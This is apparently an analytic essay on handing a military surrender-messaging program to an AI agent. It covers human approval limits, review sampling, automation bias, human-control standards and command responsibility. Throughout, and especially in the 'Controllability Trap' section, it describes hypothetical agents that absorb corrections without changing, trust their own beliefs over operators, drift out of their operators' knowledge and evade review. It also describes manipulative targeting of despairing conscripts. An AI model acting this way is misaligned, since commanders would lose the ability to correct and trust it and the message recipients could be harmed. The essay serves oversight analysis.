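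Two of the Vanderbilt researchers see it differently. In The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they accept that earlier foreign campaigns with crude bots probably had little effect, but say that "those days are over". They think the danger now is propaganda that blends unnoticed into everyday conversation. If they are right, AI companies may be catching only the clumsy operations. But the GoLaxy files do not show that subtle campaigns work, and the effect of propaganda that nobody notices is hard to measure.

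The persuasion experiments are better evidence against Brooking, but every participant had already agreed to talk. Most of the exposed campaigns failed because hardly anyone paid attention to them. An agent that sends unwanted replies to strangers will probably have the same problem, however well it argues.

A military can sometimes get past that problem by buying advertising, broadcasting a contact number across the front line or using a channel that people already follow. A conscript who writes to that number to ask whether the Americans shoot prisoners has a strong reason to read a long answer and ask another question, and a false answer could get him killed. His situation is much closer to the experiments than that of a stranger on X.

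## What changes when an agent, not an officer, approves the message

If an AI agent ran the surrender program, officials in Washington would still approve the program and the execute order. Most of the change would come in the field, where commanders now sign finished messages before release. An agent would write most of its messages after the commanders had signed.

Suppose the task force prints a contact number on its leaflets and has an agent answer incoming messages. The agent may also write first to accounts that seem to belong to the program's three audiences: conscripts, their families, and their sergeants and junior officers. It sends 20,000 replies a day.

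### Which approvals survive

| Decision | In the program today | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, audiences, themes and attribution | The Secretary of Defense approves them | No change |
| Permission to begin | The execute order gives it | No change |
| Leaflets and broadcasts | The task force commander signs each series | No change for anything the unit prepares in advance |
| Wording of replies | The 60 products include no replies | The commander approves limits, and the agent writes |
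| Choice of recipient | Planners choose groups, and chance decides who picks up a leaflet | The agent chooses each person |
| Timing | The unit plans it, and the Air Force decides when to fly | The agent chooses the minute |
| Revision after feedback | The unit redrafts and goes back to the commander | The agent revises as it goes |

The commander would still sign each series, but the staff could no longer read every message beforehand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a unit to review, among other things, the accuracy of a series's persuasive arguments. Staff officers can do that for 24 leaflets and posters because they can read all of them. For the agent, they could read its instructions and perhaps 50 practice conversations. The lawyer who once checked a single promise of good treatment would have to judge whether the instructions rule out every unlawful promise the agent might make.

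The agent would make the last three decisions in the table without anyone signing for them. It might learn that conscripts whose posts show despair answer most often, and then write mainly to them. They are all on the approved list, so no rule stops the agent, although an officer who saw the pattern might object.

The agent would also choose when to write, perhaps at three in the morning, when a frightened man is awake and alone. The leaflet program's staff can ask the Air Force to delay a drop if the artillery plans to shell the bridge, but nobody would have a similar chance to delay a private message.

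Revision is the least visible of the three. The agent might find that mentioning a man's mother gets more replies, and so mention mothers more often. A week later it might be telling men that their mothers will die of grief. Each change would be small and within the permitted themes, but no commander would have approved the result.

### A reply that did not exist when the commander signed

A conscript writes, "My brother crossed last week. Did you kill him?" None of the 60 products answers this question, so the agent has to write a reply, which is a product that did not exist when the commander approved the series.

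The rule that approval comes before production makes little sense when an agent produces and sends a reply within the same few seconds. A strict commander could treat every reply as a new product and hold it for a signature, which would end most conversations. A more permissive commander could treat replies as a way of delivering a series that already has approval. That would formally comply with the rule, but the approval would cover words that nobody had read.

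The Pentagon faced this problem with human writers. Regional commanders had long complained that a terrorist could post a beheading video immediately while they waited for approval of their own videos and themes (Silverberg and Heimann, 2009, *An Ever-Expanding War*). In June 2007 Gordon England, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, let those commanders approve two-way online exchanges, including email, blogs and chat rooms. Until then they had needed permission from senior officials in Washington.

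England's 2007 memorandum, which later policy may have replaced, was an early case of approval of limits. It required exchanges to be "accurate and true in fact and intent", allowed only public affairs staff to deal with journalists, and directed commanders to coordinate with the US ambassador "as appropriate". It also let contractors take part under "rigorous" government oversight. Silverberg and Heimann, who had worked on these programs, noted that instant exchanges were hard to oversee in practice. They were writing about people typing, each of whom could manage only a few conversations at a time. An agent could manage many more, which would make oversight much harder.

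### Reading every reply

Reviewing 20,000 replies at two minutes each takes about 667 hours, which is a day's work for 84 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. If each person has two days off a week, the unit needs about 118 reviewers. They must all read the conscripts' language well enough to notice a careless promise.

The AI that outperformed champion debaters averaged 294 words per reply, which takes more than a minute to read at an ordinary speed. A reviewer with two minutes per reply would have less than a minute left to read the conscript's question, check the facts and decide.

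Bad drafts take longer to correct. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on a similar task, in which doctors correct software-drafted replies to patients. If one in 20 of the surrender program's replies needed ten extra minutes of rewriting, the program would need another 167 hours of work a day, or 21 more people.

Better tools could reduce the load. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant made reviewers more accurate and 24 to 34 percent faster at checking court cases against a list of legal requirements. The same saving would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 84 to between 55 and 64. But a court file contains most of the evidence the reviewer needs, whereas a reply about a safe crossing may depend on that night's artillery plans.

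The unit could also have software pick out the risky replies. If the software sent only 3 percent of all replies to people, reviewing those 600 would take 20 hours of work, split among three reviewers. This is the most practical way to keep people involved at such a volume, but the software would decide which messages a person sees, and any risky replies it missed would go out unread.

### Checking a sample

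A unit that cannot read every reply could read 300 chosen at random in ten hours. Finding no violations among them would be only partly reassuring, because some of the unread replies could still break a rule.

If 1 percent of all replies broke a rule, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. At any higher violation rate, the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean items in the sample is a quick way to estimate this bound. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the same shortcut to estimate that certifying an error rate below 4.5 percent takes about 67 clean audits.

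If one percent of 20,000 daily replies break the rules, that is 200 violations a day. The true number may be zero, but the sample cannot rule out 200. To rule out more than ten a day, the unit would need to check about 6,000 replies and find no violations, which would take 25 people a full shift.

The calculation also assumes that the agent does not change. If the agent learns on Monday night that promising a quick return home brings more men across the bridge, a clean sample from Monday is poor evidence about Tuesday's replies. For the same reason, the unit cannot safely treat 300 replies read each day for 20 days as one sample of 6,000. For the bound to hold, a commander would have to stop the agent from learning between samples and so lose some of its ability to adapt, which is much of the reason for using it.

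Random samples also tend to miss rare problems. Suppose the agent goes wrong only when relatives ask about a missing man, which happens 50 times a day. A sample of 300 would miss all 50 replies about 47 percent of the time. The unit could read more conversations of that kind, but only if somebody had anticipated the problem.

### Why reviewers approve bad drafts

The arithmetic so far depends on a reviewer noticing a bad reply when they read it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and check its output too little. When it becomes routine, reviewers rubber-stamp drafts, approving them without really judging them.

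The closest experiment to reviewing an influence agent's replies comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted answers, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that they submitted 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and that 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one answer containing an error. The doctors were experts doing a familiar task and had only 18 drafts to read, whereas a reviewer spending two minutes on each draft would read 240 in an eight-hour shift.

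*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that helps explain how reviewers miss errors. Each of 36 people completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

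Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed, so asking reviewers whether they feel sure would not have revealed the problem. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved a defect and 5.8 when they did not. If reading the agent's replies carefully took proportionally longer too, the unit would need more than 150 reviewers instead of 84.

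A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a few good drafts may be enough to make a reviewer less careful, and most of an influence agent's drafts would probably be good.

Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from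 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

Nine of the experiments covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested specialists on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online volunteers with little reason to be careful.

Soldiers may also be less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analyzed, compared with 9 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets had training in AI, but they took part three years after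 the civilians, so the comparison cannot show that training caused the difference.

The cadets also had to judge for themselves before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer of drafted messages normally starts from the agent's draft. A unit could copy the experiment by having reviewers decide what a reply should say before they open the draft, but that would take far more than two minutes.

These results weaken the sampling calculation too. If reviewers noticed only 28 of 71 violations, as in the programming experiment, 300 apparently clean replies would be compatible with a violation rate of about 2.5 percent, or 500 violations a day instead of 200. The detection rate for influence messages is unknown, but a unit could estimate it by planting bad replies in the sample and counting how many its reviewers catch.

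Replacing the human reviewers with a second AI would not necessarily help. *Counting the Bandages* reports a test in which a language model reviewed another system's drafts. When the researchers told the model that 3 percent of drafts were faulty, although the true figure was 30 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they gave it the true figure, it looked something up every time. The test covered only one model, but it suggests that a checker could check less carefully if its instructions described the influence agent as reliable.

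### Six failures in "The Controllability Trap"

The calculations above treat the agent as a source of messages, some of them bad. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that a commander's order may not produce the intended change. It identifies six ways this can happen with military AI agents and proposes a remedy for each. Most of its examples involve drones and sensors, so the invented river examples below test the ideas on influence work.

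| Failure | At the river | Main remedy | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence: the agent misreads an instruction | Told to stress humane treatment, it promises men that they will be home in a month | Test sample instructions before use, including with planted false information | Good |
| Correction absorption: it accepts a correction but barely changes | Told to stop promising a quick return, it writes "your mother will see you soon" | Measure how far behavior changes after a correction | Good |
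| Belief resistance: it trusts its own evidence over the operator's | It keeps assuming that men fear their officers, although prisoners say they feared being shot after capture | Show confidence and sources, require deference, reset the belief | Partial |
| Commitment irreversibility: small actions add up to something permanent | Thousands of small assurances create a policy on prisoners that nobody adopted | Set a budget for irreversible actions | Poor |
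| State divergence: the operator no longer knows what it is doing | The commander thinks it is discussing food, but it is discussing officers' crimes | Hold regular checkpoints | Partial |
| Cascade severance: agents in a group set off one another's defenses | The writing and checking agents treat each other as compromised and resist orders | Isolate agents that fail tests | Limited |

Sahoo's test for corrections is the most useful. It divides the actual change by the change the operator intended. Suppose 30 percent of replies promise a quick return home, and the commander orders the agent to stop making that promise. If the share falls only to 18 percent, the agent has made 12 of the intended 30 percentage points of change, a ratio of 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for a large correction and 0.6 for a moderate one. The unit would have to count replies by their meaning instead of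 their wording, because the line about the man's mother conveys the same promise without any forbidden phrase.

Checkpoints fit influence operations less well because the agent sends so many messages. In Sahoo's example, checkpoints come every 15 minutes, and the influence agent would send about 208 replies in that time. The commander would have to rely on a summary written by the agent itself, which could be accurate about the main topics and still leave out the one conversation that mattered.

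The irreversibility budget works worst. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible), and the agent must stop and ask a person when the total reaches the budget. A conscript can't unread a message, so every reply deserves a high score, and a budget of 5, the figure Sahoo gives each drone, would run out after five replies. If each reply scored only 0.001, the budget would last for 5,000 replies, or six hours, but 1,000 harmless remarks about soup would use as much of it as a single promise of asylum. A ban on certain promises would work better than a running total.

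Sahoo's Control Quality Score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the lowest of the six measurements. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they enter a preset safe state. Software outside the agents enforces these limits so that the agents cannot reason their way around them.

In Sahoo's worked example, eight drones are watching a contested river crossing when an enemy feeds them false data. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, then recovers to 0.86 after the commander resets one drone's beliefs. The numbers are invented, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements still need calibration. The numbers also seem inconsistent, because the score for corrections appears to use one target at the start and a lower one during the crisis. With the first target throughout, the score would have fallen to 0.40 instead of 0.58, at the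 boundary of a much stricter level.

Restricting an influence agent to "reversible actions only" would mean sending nothing. A drone can usually hold its position safely, but a man halfway across a bridge who asks the agent whether to keep walking needs an answer. The agent's safe state would therefore need either a pre-approved message or a person ready to take over.

Sahoo warns that an enemy could exploit this through "denial-of-governance", deliberately lowering the control score to force agents into restricted operation. Doing this to drones might require faking sensor data, but anyone who found a leaflet from the surrender program could flood its number with strange messages until the safeguards silenced the agent.

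The six measurements in the score also omit two of the most important questions in influence work, whether the recipients are on the approved list and whether the messages are true. An agent that obeyed every correction could therefore get an excellent score while sending messages to Americans.

### The comparison with junior soldiers

People who want faster approval can fairly reply that commanders already let junior soldiers say things nobody has approved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list face-to-face contact with residents among the ordinary ways of delivering messages, and they favor "decentralized execution" under central direction. If a conscript shouts a question across the river, the 20-year-old with the loudspeaker gives an answer that, like an agent's, did not exist when the commander signed the series.

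Slow approval can also get people killed. If a conscript asks at midnight whether he can cross at dawn and his question waits 12 hours for a reviewer, he may walk into shellfire or stay in a trench that the artillery is about to hit. Reviewers would also block good messages as well as bad ones. The cadets in the aircraft experiment rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of the trials analyzed, about as often as the civilians did, although Kahn and colleagues note that some may simply have been confident in their first answers.

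How much freedom an agent should have also depends on the audience. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that it would not be so concerning if foreign soldiers expected a raid by helicopter on Wednesday when it was actually coming by boat on Tuesday. That is a fair argument for giving an agent more freedom in deceiving enemy troops than in addressing civilians. It does not apply well to the surrender program, which works only if enemy soldiers can believe what they read.

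In some respects the agent is easier to supervise than the soldier. It can keep a complete record of its conversations, while most of what a soldier says to villagers is never written down. It does not get tired or angry. A commander can also correct every copy of the agent at once, which is much quicker than retraining a battalion.

The comparison holds best for one agent that conducts a few conversations under an officer who reads the record every evening, and it weakens as the number of conversations grows. If a soldier can manage 40 exchanges a day, sending 20,000 replies in a day would take 500 soldiers. An army that sent 500 soldiers would also send sergeants and lieutenants, who would overhear some of the conversations and notice when one went wrong. The agent has no equivalent supervision unless the unit adds reviewers.

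A soldier's situation also limits him in ways that nobody has to write down. He can speak only to people within earshot, so he will not accidentally recruit a teenager in the United States. His uniform shows whom he works for. If he sees shells landing near a bridge, he will stop telling people to cross it, whatever his script says.

The biggest difference is that an agent can be copied. Suppose 500 soldiers together give 20,000 answers a day, and each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. They will give about 200 wrong answers on a typical day, and rarely more than 230. The mistakes will also differ, so conscripts who compare the answers they heard may notice that something is wrong.

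Now suppose the agent has the same average error rate, but its mistakes have a common cause, such as an outdated file of safe crossings that affects every reply on one day in 100. On 99 days it makes no mistakes, so reviewers find none in their samples. On the other day, all 20,000 replies direct men to the same wrong bridge. A reviewer who knew that the crossing had changed would notice the problem in the first reply they read that day. But the agent sends more than 800 replies an hour, so hundreds of men could have the wrong directions before anyone stopped it.

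## Human control and responsibility when no weapon is involved

If an AI agent sends people to the wrong bridge and they die there, investigators will ask whether anyone really controlled the agent and who is responsible for the deaths. Governments have debated both questions for more than ten years, but almost always in relation to weapons. Their best-known answer is *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for what a system does.

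### How the idea entered the weapons debate

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group was worried about weapons that would find and attack targets without a person judging each attack. The phrase spread partly because governments could support it without agreeing on how much control is "meaningful".

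States still disagree about which term to use for human control over autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN talks on these weapons, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as competing terms.

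The Pentagon sorts weapons into three levels of autonomy that roughly match the three arrangements for an influence agent. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target, much as an officer approves each message. An operator-supervised weapon can select targets while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention, much as an agent would send messages within limits an officer had approved.

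### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. For machines, they set two conditions:

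- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A system that runs alone for an hour can meet both. Having a person operate the system may not be enough to meet them if that person does not understand what the controls do.

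In the surrender program, the commander wants conscripts to leave the war alive. An agent tracks that reason if its messages change whenever that reason requires it. If it learns that artillery will hit a bridge at dawn, it should stop recommending the bridge. An agent trained to maximize replies might instead keep mentioning men's mothers as long as the men answered, even if none of them surrendered. Planners could test whether an agent tracks the commander's reason by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the messages change with it.

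Tracking protects the commander more than the audience. An agent could have closely followed the wishes of the people behind the Sinovac posts and still frightened Filipinos away from a vaccine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to *relevant moral* reasons, so one could object that spiting a rival is not one. But someone has to raise that objection, because checking whether the agent obeyed won't expose the problem.

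The tracing condition is harder to satisfy because it requires one person to understand both the system and its likely effects, and that knowledge is usually divided. The commander knows the river and the artillery plan but may not know that the model makes more false claims when told to supply plenty of facts. The contractor's engineer knows this about the model but does not know about the river. A general's signature alone does not meet the condition. The unit would need to train an officer in how the agent behaves, and retrain that officer whenever the agent changes.

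### When the agent interprets its own orders

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some agents make it impossible for people to exercise judgment. The paper covers only lethal uses, especially "data fusion", which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies four features that make language-model agents useful for this work and also move decisions away from people. The right column below applies these features to the surrender program.

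| Feature | Davidovic's battlefield | The surrender program |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent sends another sensor to look, or decides when to consult a person | It decides whom to write to, and which questions an officer should see |
| Interpretation | It combines a drone image, an intercept and a spoken order | It decides what "stress humane treatment" allows it to promise |
| Goal-directed behavior | It breaks "maintain air superiority" into smaller goals and reorders them | It turns "reduce resistance" into "make the men distrust their sergeants" |
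| Dynamic memory | It recalls that a similar radar pattern came before an ambush | It recalls which fears made other men reply |

Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum for human control, that a person's judgment must help explain why an outcome happened. Pressing the final button is not enough. If a police officer tells a prosecutor about a suspect's gun but leaves out the video that proves the suspect's alibi, the prosecutor still signs the charges, but people would cite the officer's omission to explain why an innocent person ended up in court. An agent that selects the evidence a commander sees is in the same position as the officer.

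Davidovic considers three replies. The first is that people exercise judgment when they build and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that this counts for something, but argues that an agent that sets its own smaller goals and changes its plans can move too far from what its developers and commanders intended. The second is that people can oversee the agent as it works. Davidovic answers that real-time oversight would need a second AI system, so people would be judging whether the agent performs as expected instead of judging the facts. The third is that a person still makes the final decision to strike, and Davidovic offers the story of the prosecutor as an answer.

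Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal settings under current and foreseeable conditions. Because a ban would be unrealistic, Davidovic asks governments to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it has become "window-dressing", and to put more effort into testing and into parts of the system that no language model interprets.

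In one respect the argument applies even more strongly to an influence agent. A commander who receives a list of targets can still refuse to strike, whereas an agent working within approved limits sends the message itself. But the argument is persuasive largely because strikes kill people, and most messages about soup and blankets do not. The result of the minimum test also depends on the case. If the agent recommends the southern bridge, a staff officer's judgment explains much of that recommendation when the officer's file says the bridge is open, but almost none of it when the agent has inferred this from other men's chats.

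### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, a group of researchers mostly at Australian universities, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same technology. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), they object that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and they propose a standard of meaningful human *command* instead.

The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. Australian doctrine describes command through five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Under *mission command*, which grew out of Prussian practice about 150 years ago, the commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues note that NATO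 and many Western armed forces say they use mission command, though they apply it in quite different ways.

Mission command describes a general's relationship to an influence agent better than "control" does. Nobody can read 20,000 replies a day, and checking a sample cannot rule out rare failures. A general can still set an intent, assign roles, write constraints and monitor progress, which are the four functions of mission command that Hepworth and colleagues cite.

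But mission command also relies on qualities in the subordinate, including mutual trust based on competence, a shared understanding of the problem and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues assess whether machines can meet such principles and answer "Yes and No" for several, depending on the context. Accountability is also difficult, because a lieutenant knows that promising asylum against orders could end his career, while an agent faces no such penalty. Someone else therefore has to take the lieutenant's share of the responsibility. Calling the arrangement "command" does not show that anyone has the understanding needed to trace responsibility to them.

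### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The main American rule on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023).

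The directive backs that phrase with some strong procedures. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change in the algorithms, mission, environment or intended targets requires a new review. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching it on and off.

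These requirements mostly do not apply to an influence agent. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. An agent that posts on social media could fall under more than one of these exclusions.

One argument for including influence agents is that the directive covers "non-kinetic" as well as kinetic force, and soldiers often call influence non-kinetic. But the word "force" fits a weapon that jams a radar or disables an engine much better than it fits a letter to a conscript. An agent that lures a soldier into an ambush could more plausibly be called part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That reasoning might cover the agent that sets the ambush, but not the one that answers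 fishermen's questions about mines.

The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles apply to its AI capabilities in general, not only to weapons. They require personnel to use appropriate judgment and care, to remain responsible for AI, and to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't require the two rounds of senior approval that some autonomous weapons need. An engineer could update an influence agent's model in a way that makes it more persuasive and less accurate, without triggering the review that a similar change to an autonomous weapon might need.

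The 2023 text of the directive may no longer describe current policy. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Such a change would leave influence agents as free as before and bring the weapons rules closer to the looser treatment that influence agents already get.

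Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona worried that a hasty revision could weaken the rules. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the dangers if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force (Gallego, 2026). Congress has its own proposals. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers one set, and LawAI, a legal research group, notes provisions on autonomous weapons policy in drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan announced a bill in March 2026 that would require a person to decide "when and how" autonomous weapons launch, according to Good Morning America (2026). It would also ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance and reserve nuclear decisions for the president. These provisions would not cover an agent that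 wrote to foreign fishermen, because it would not launch weapons, conduct mass surveillance or make nuclear decisions.

The Pentagon's newest organization for autonomy has a similar focus. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. Planners hope to have it working by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo that gives the command's approved mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement does not mention influence software.

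### The UN talks and the wider declarations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They work by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. The December 18, 2025 version of their draft, which Davidovic quotes, sets a standard of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". This standard is meant to ensure that lethal autonomous weapons comply with international law, particularly the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters, on proportionality and on precautions in attack.

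The negotiating group's mandate required it to report to a conference of the treaty's members in late 2026. The mandate concerns lethal weapons, so even a binding treaty that copied the draft word for word would not apply to an agent that only writes messages.

Broader statements on military AI also cover agents used for influence operations, but they are less demanding than those on weapons. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under it, senior officials should oversee "high-consequence" uses of military AI, including uses other than weapons. A campaign to influence a country's response to an epidemic could reasonably qualify, but the declaration is not binding and each government decides what counts as high-consequence.

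Davidovic also quotes the 2025 report of a commission that came out of REAIM, a separate series of international summits. The commission wants to preserve "human moral agency", the ability to judge right and wrong in context while remaining responsible for the choice. That idea suits influence work well, because a reviewer may have to decide whether a true message to a desperate man is cruel. But the commission's main concern about human judgment is its erosion in decisions about using force.

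The British and NATO wordings in this table come from The Cove.

| Standard | What it asks for | Would it cover an influence agent? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Usually not |
| US AI ethical principles | Judgment, care and the ability to deactivate | Yes, in general terms |
| UN draft of December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | No, only lethal weapons |
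| 2023 Political Declaration | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Possibly |
| British defense policy | "Appropriate human oversight" | Probably, since it concerns defense AI generally |
| NATO principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Yes, in general terms |

None of these standards says whether a person must read a message before it goes out.

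### Hegseth and the commanders

American leaders differ publicly about how cautious to be with military AI. Hegseth told SpaceX employees in January 2026 that he wanted AI that works "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) contrasts this with remarks by Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of SOCOM, at a special forces conference in Tampa. Bradley said troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but said people must first be confident that it will direct violence only where they intend.

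Hegseth, a civilian leader, and Bradley, an officer, differed in emphasis, and the AP story does not show Bradley defying an order or opposing Hegseth by name. The open dispute was with the AI company Anthropic, which objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Melissa Johnson, SOCOM's top acquisition official, was closer to Bradley's position, saying the command uses AI "not to replace operator judgment" but to improve it.

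Bradley's command has asked for influence agents, so his caution is relevant here, but he was talking about violence. An officer could agree with him and still let an agent argue with strangers unsupervised. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 were also concerned with lethal force when they warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

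### Whether influence deserves the same standard

Messages can kill. A false evacuation route can send families into shellfire, and a false rumor about a medicine can keep people from taking it. An important difference from a missile is that the person who acts on the message makes the final choice. But that choice means less when the sender controls the facts it rests on, as when a mother asks for a safe road and gets a wrong answer.

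A second concern is self-government. Foreign citizens cannot vote an American commander out of office, and they cannot argue openly with a government that poses as their neighbors. If a large share of the participants in a local debate are software, residents may misjudge what their own community wants. This can happen even if nothing said about the port, the election or the mines is false. The harm is difficult to measure, and most known campaigns have been too small to cause it.

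The risk of escalation gives governments a more selfish reason for restraint. In December 2016, a fake news site invented an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, apparently believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The exchange did not escalate, and no military AI agent was involved. But an agent that answers thousands of accounts during a crisis might make an empty threat to someone who commands troops.

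People who oppose extending the standard have good arguments. Most harm from messages, unlike death, can be reversed. For example, a navy can correct a wrong date on a poster. Speech also isn't force, and a government that treated every persuasive text as a weapon would give censors an excuse to suppress speech. And if the standard required an officer to approve every reply, the delay could be fatal for someone like a conscript who asks at midnight about a crossing at dawn.

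These objections succeed against a rule that treats every message alike, but they are weaker against a rule based on what a message asks people to do. A correction may come in time for someone who has read a false claim about soldiers' rations, but not for someone who has already followed false advice to cross a dangerous bridge. Advice to move, surrender, refuse treatment or report a neighbor could therefore need the kind of human judgment that governments want for weapons, while claims about rations would not. The argument about censorship is strongest for open debate among citizens and offers little support for an army's right to deceive foreigners through software.

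Harm to self-government does not fit this division well. Ten thousand individually harmless remarks from fake local personas could distort a debate without encouraging anyone to do anything dangerous. Controlling that harm would require restricting the whole campaign, such as through limits on its size and use of personas.

### What a commander must know to be guilty

If control fails and somebody dies, military leaders can be criminally liable under *command responsibility* for war crimes by their subordinates, even if the leaders didn't order the crimes. In 1946, the US Supreme Court upheld a military commission's authority to try General Tomoyuki Yamashita on this basis after Japanese troops committed atrocities in the Philippines.

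The doctrine of command responsibility has three main elements: the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, had the required knowledge of it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The required knowledge varies by treaty. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I covers commanders who knew that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, or who had information that should have led them to that conclusion. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, also covers military commanders who "should have known".

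The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders were liable only if they had some information available that put them on notice, and that failing to look for it was not enough by itself. This requirement could matter for an influence agent. The agent keeps a record of every conversation, so in one sense all the information is available, but a general with 20,000 new replies a day in a database may have read none of them. A court would have to decide whether an unread record counts as notice. A short report that the agent had sent three families to a closed bridge would be much clearer evidence of notice.

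Command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one because it has no intent in the legal sense. If an officer deliberately uses an agent to produce a message that lures people to their deaths, the officer has committed a crime, and superiors may be liable for failing to stop it. If the agent produces the same message through an error, there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible.

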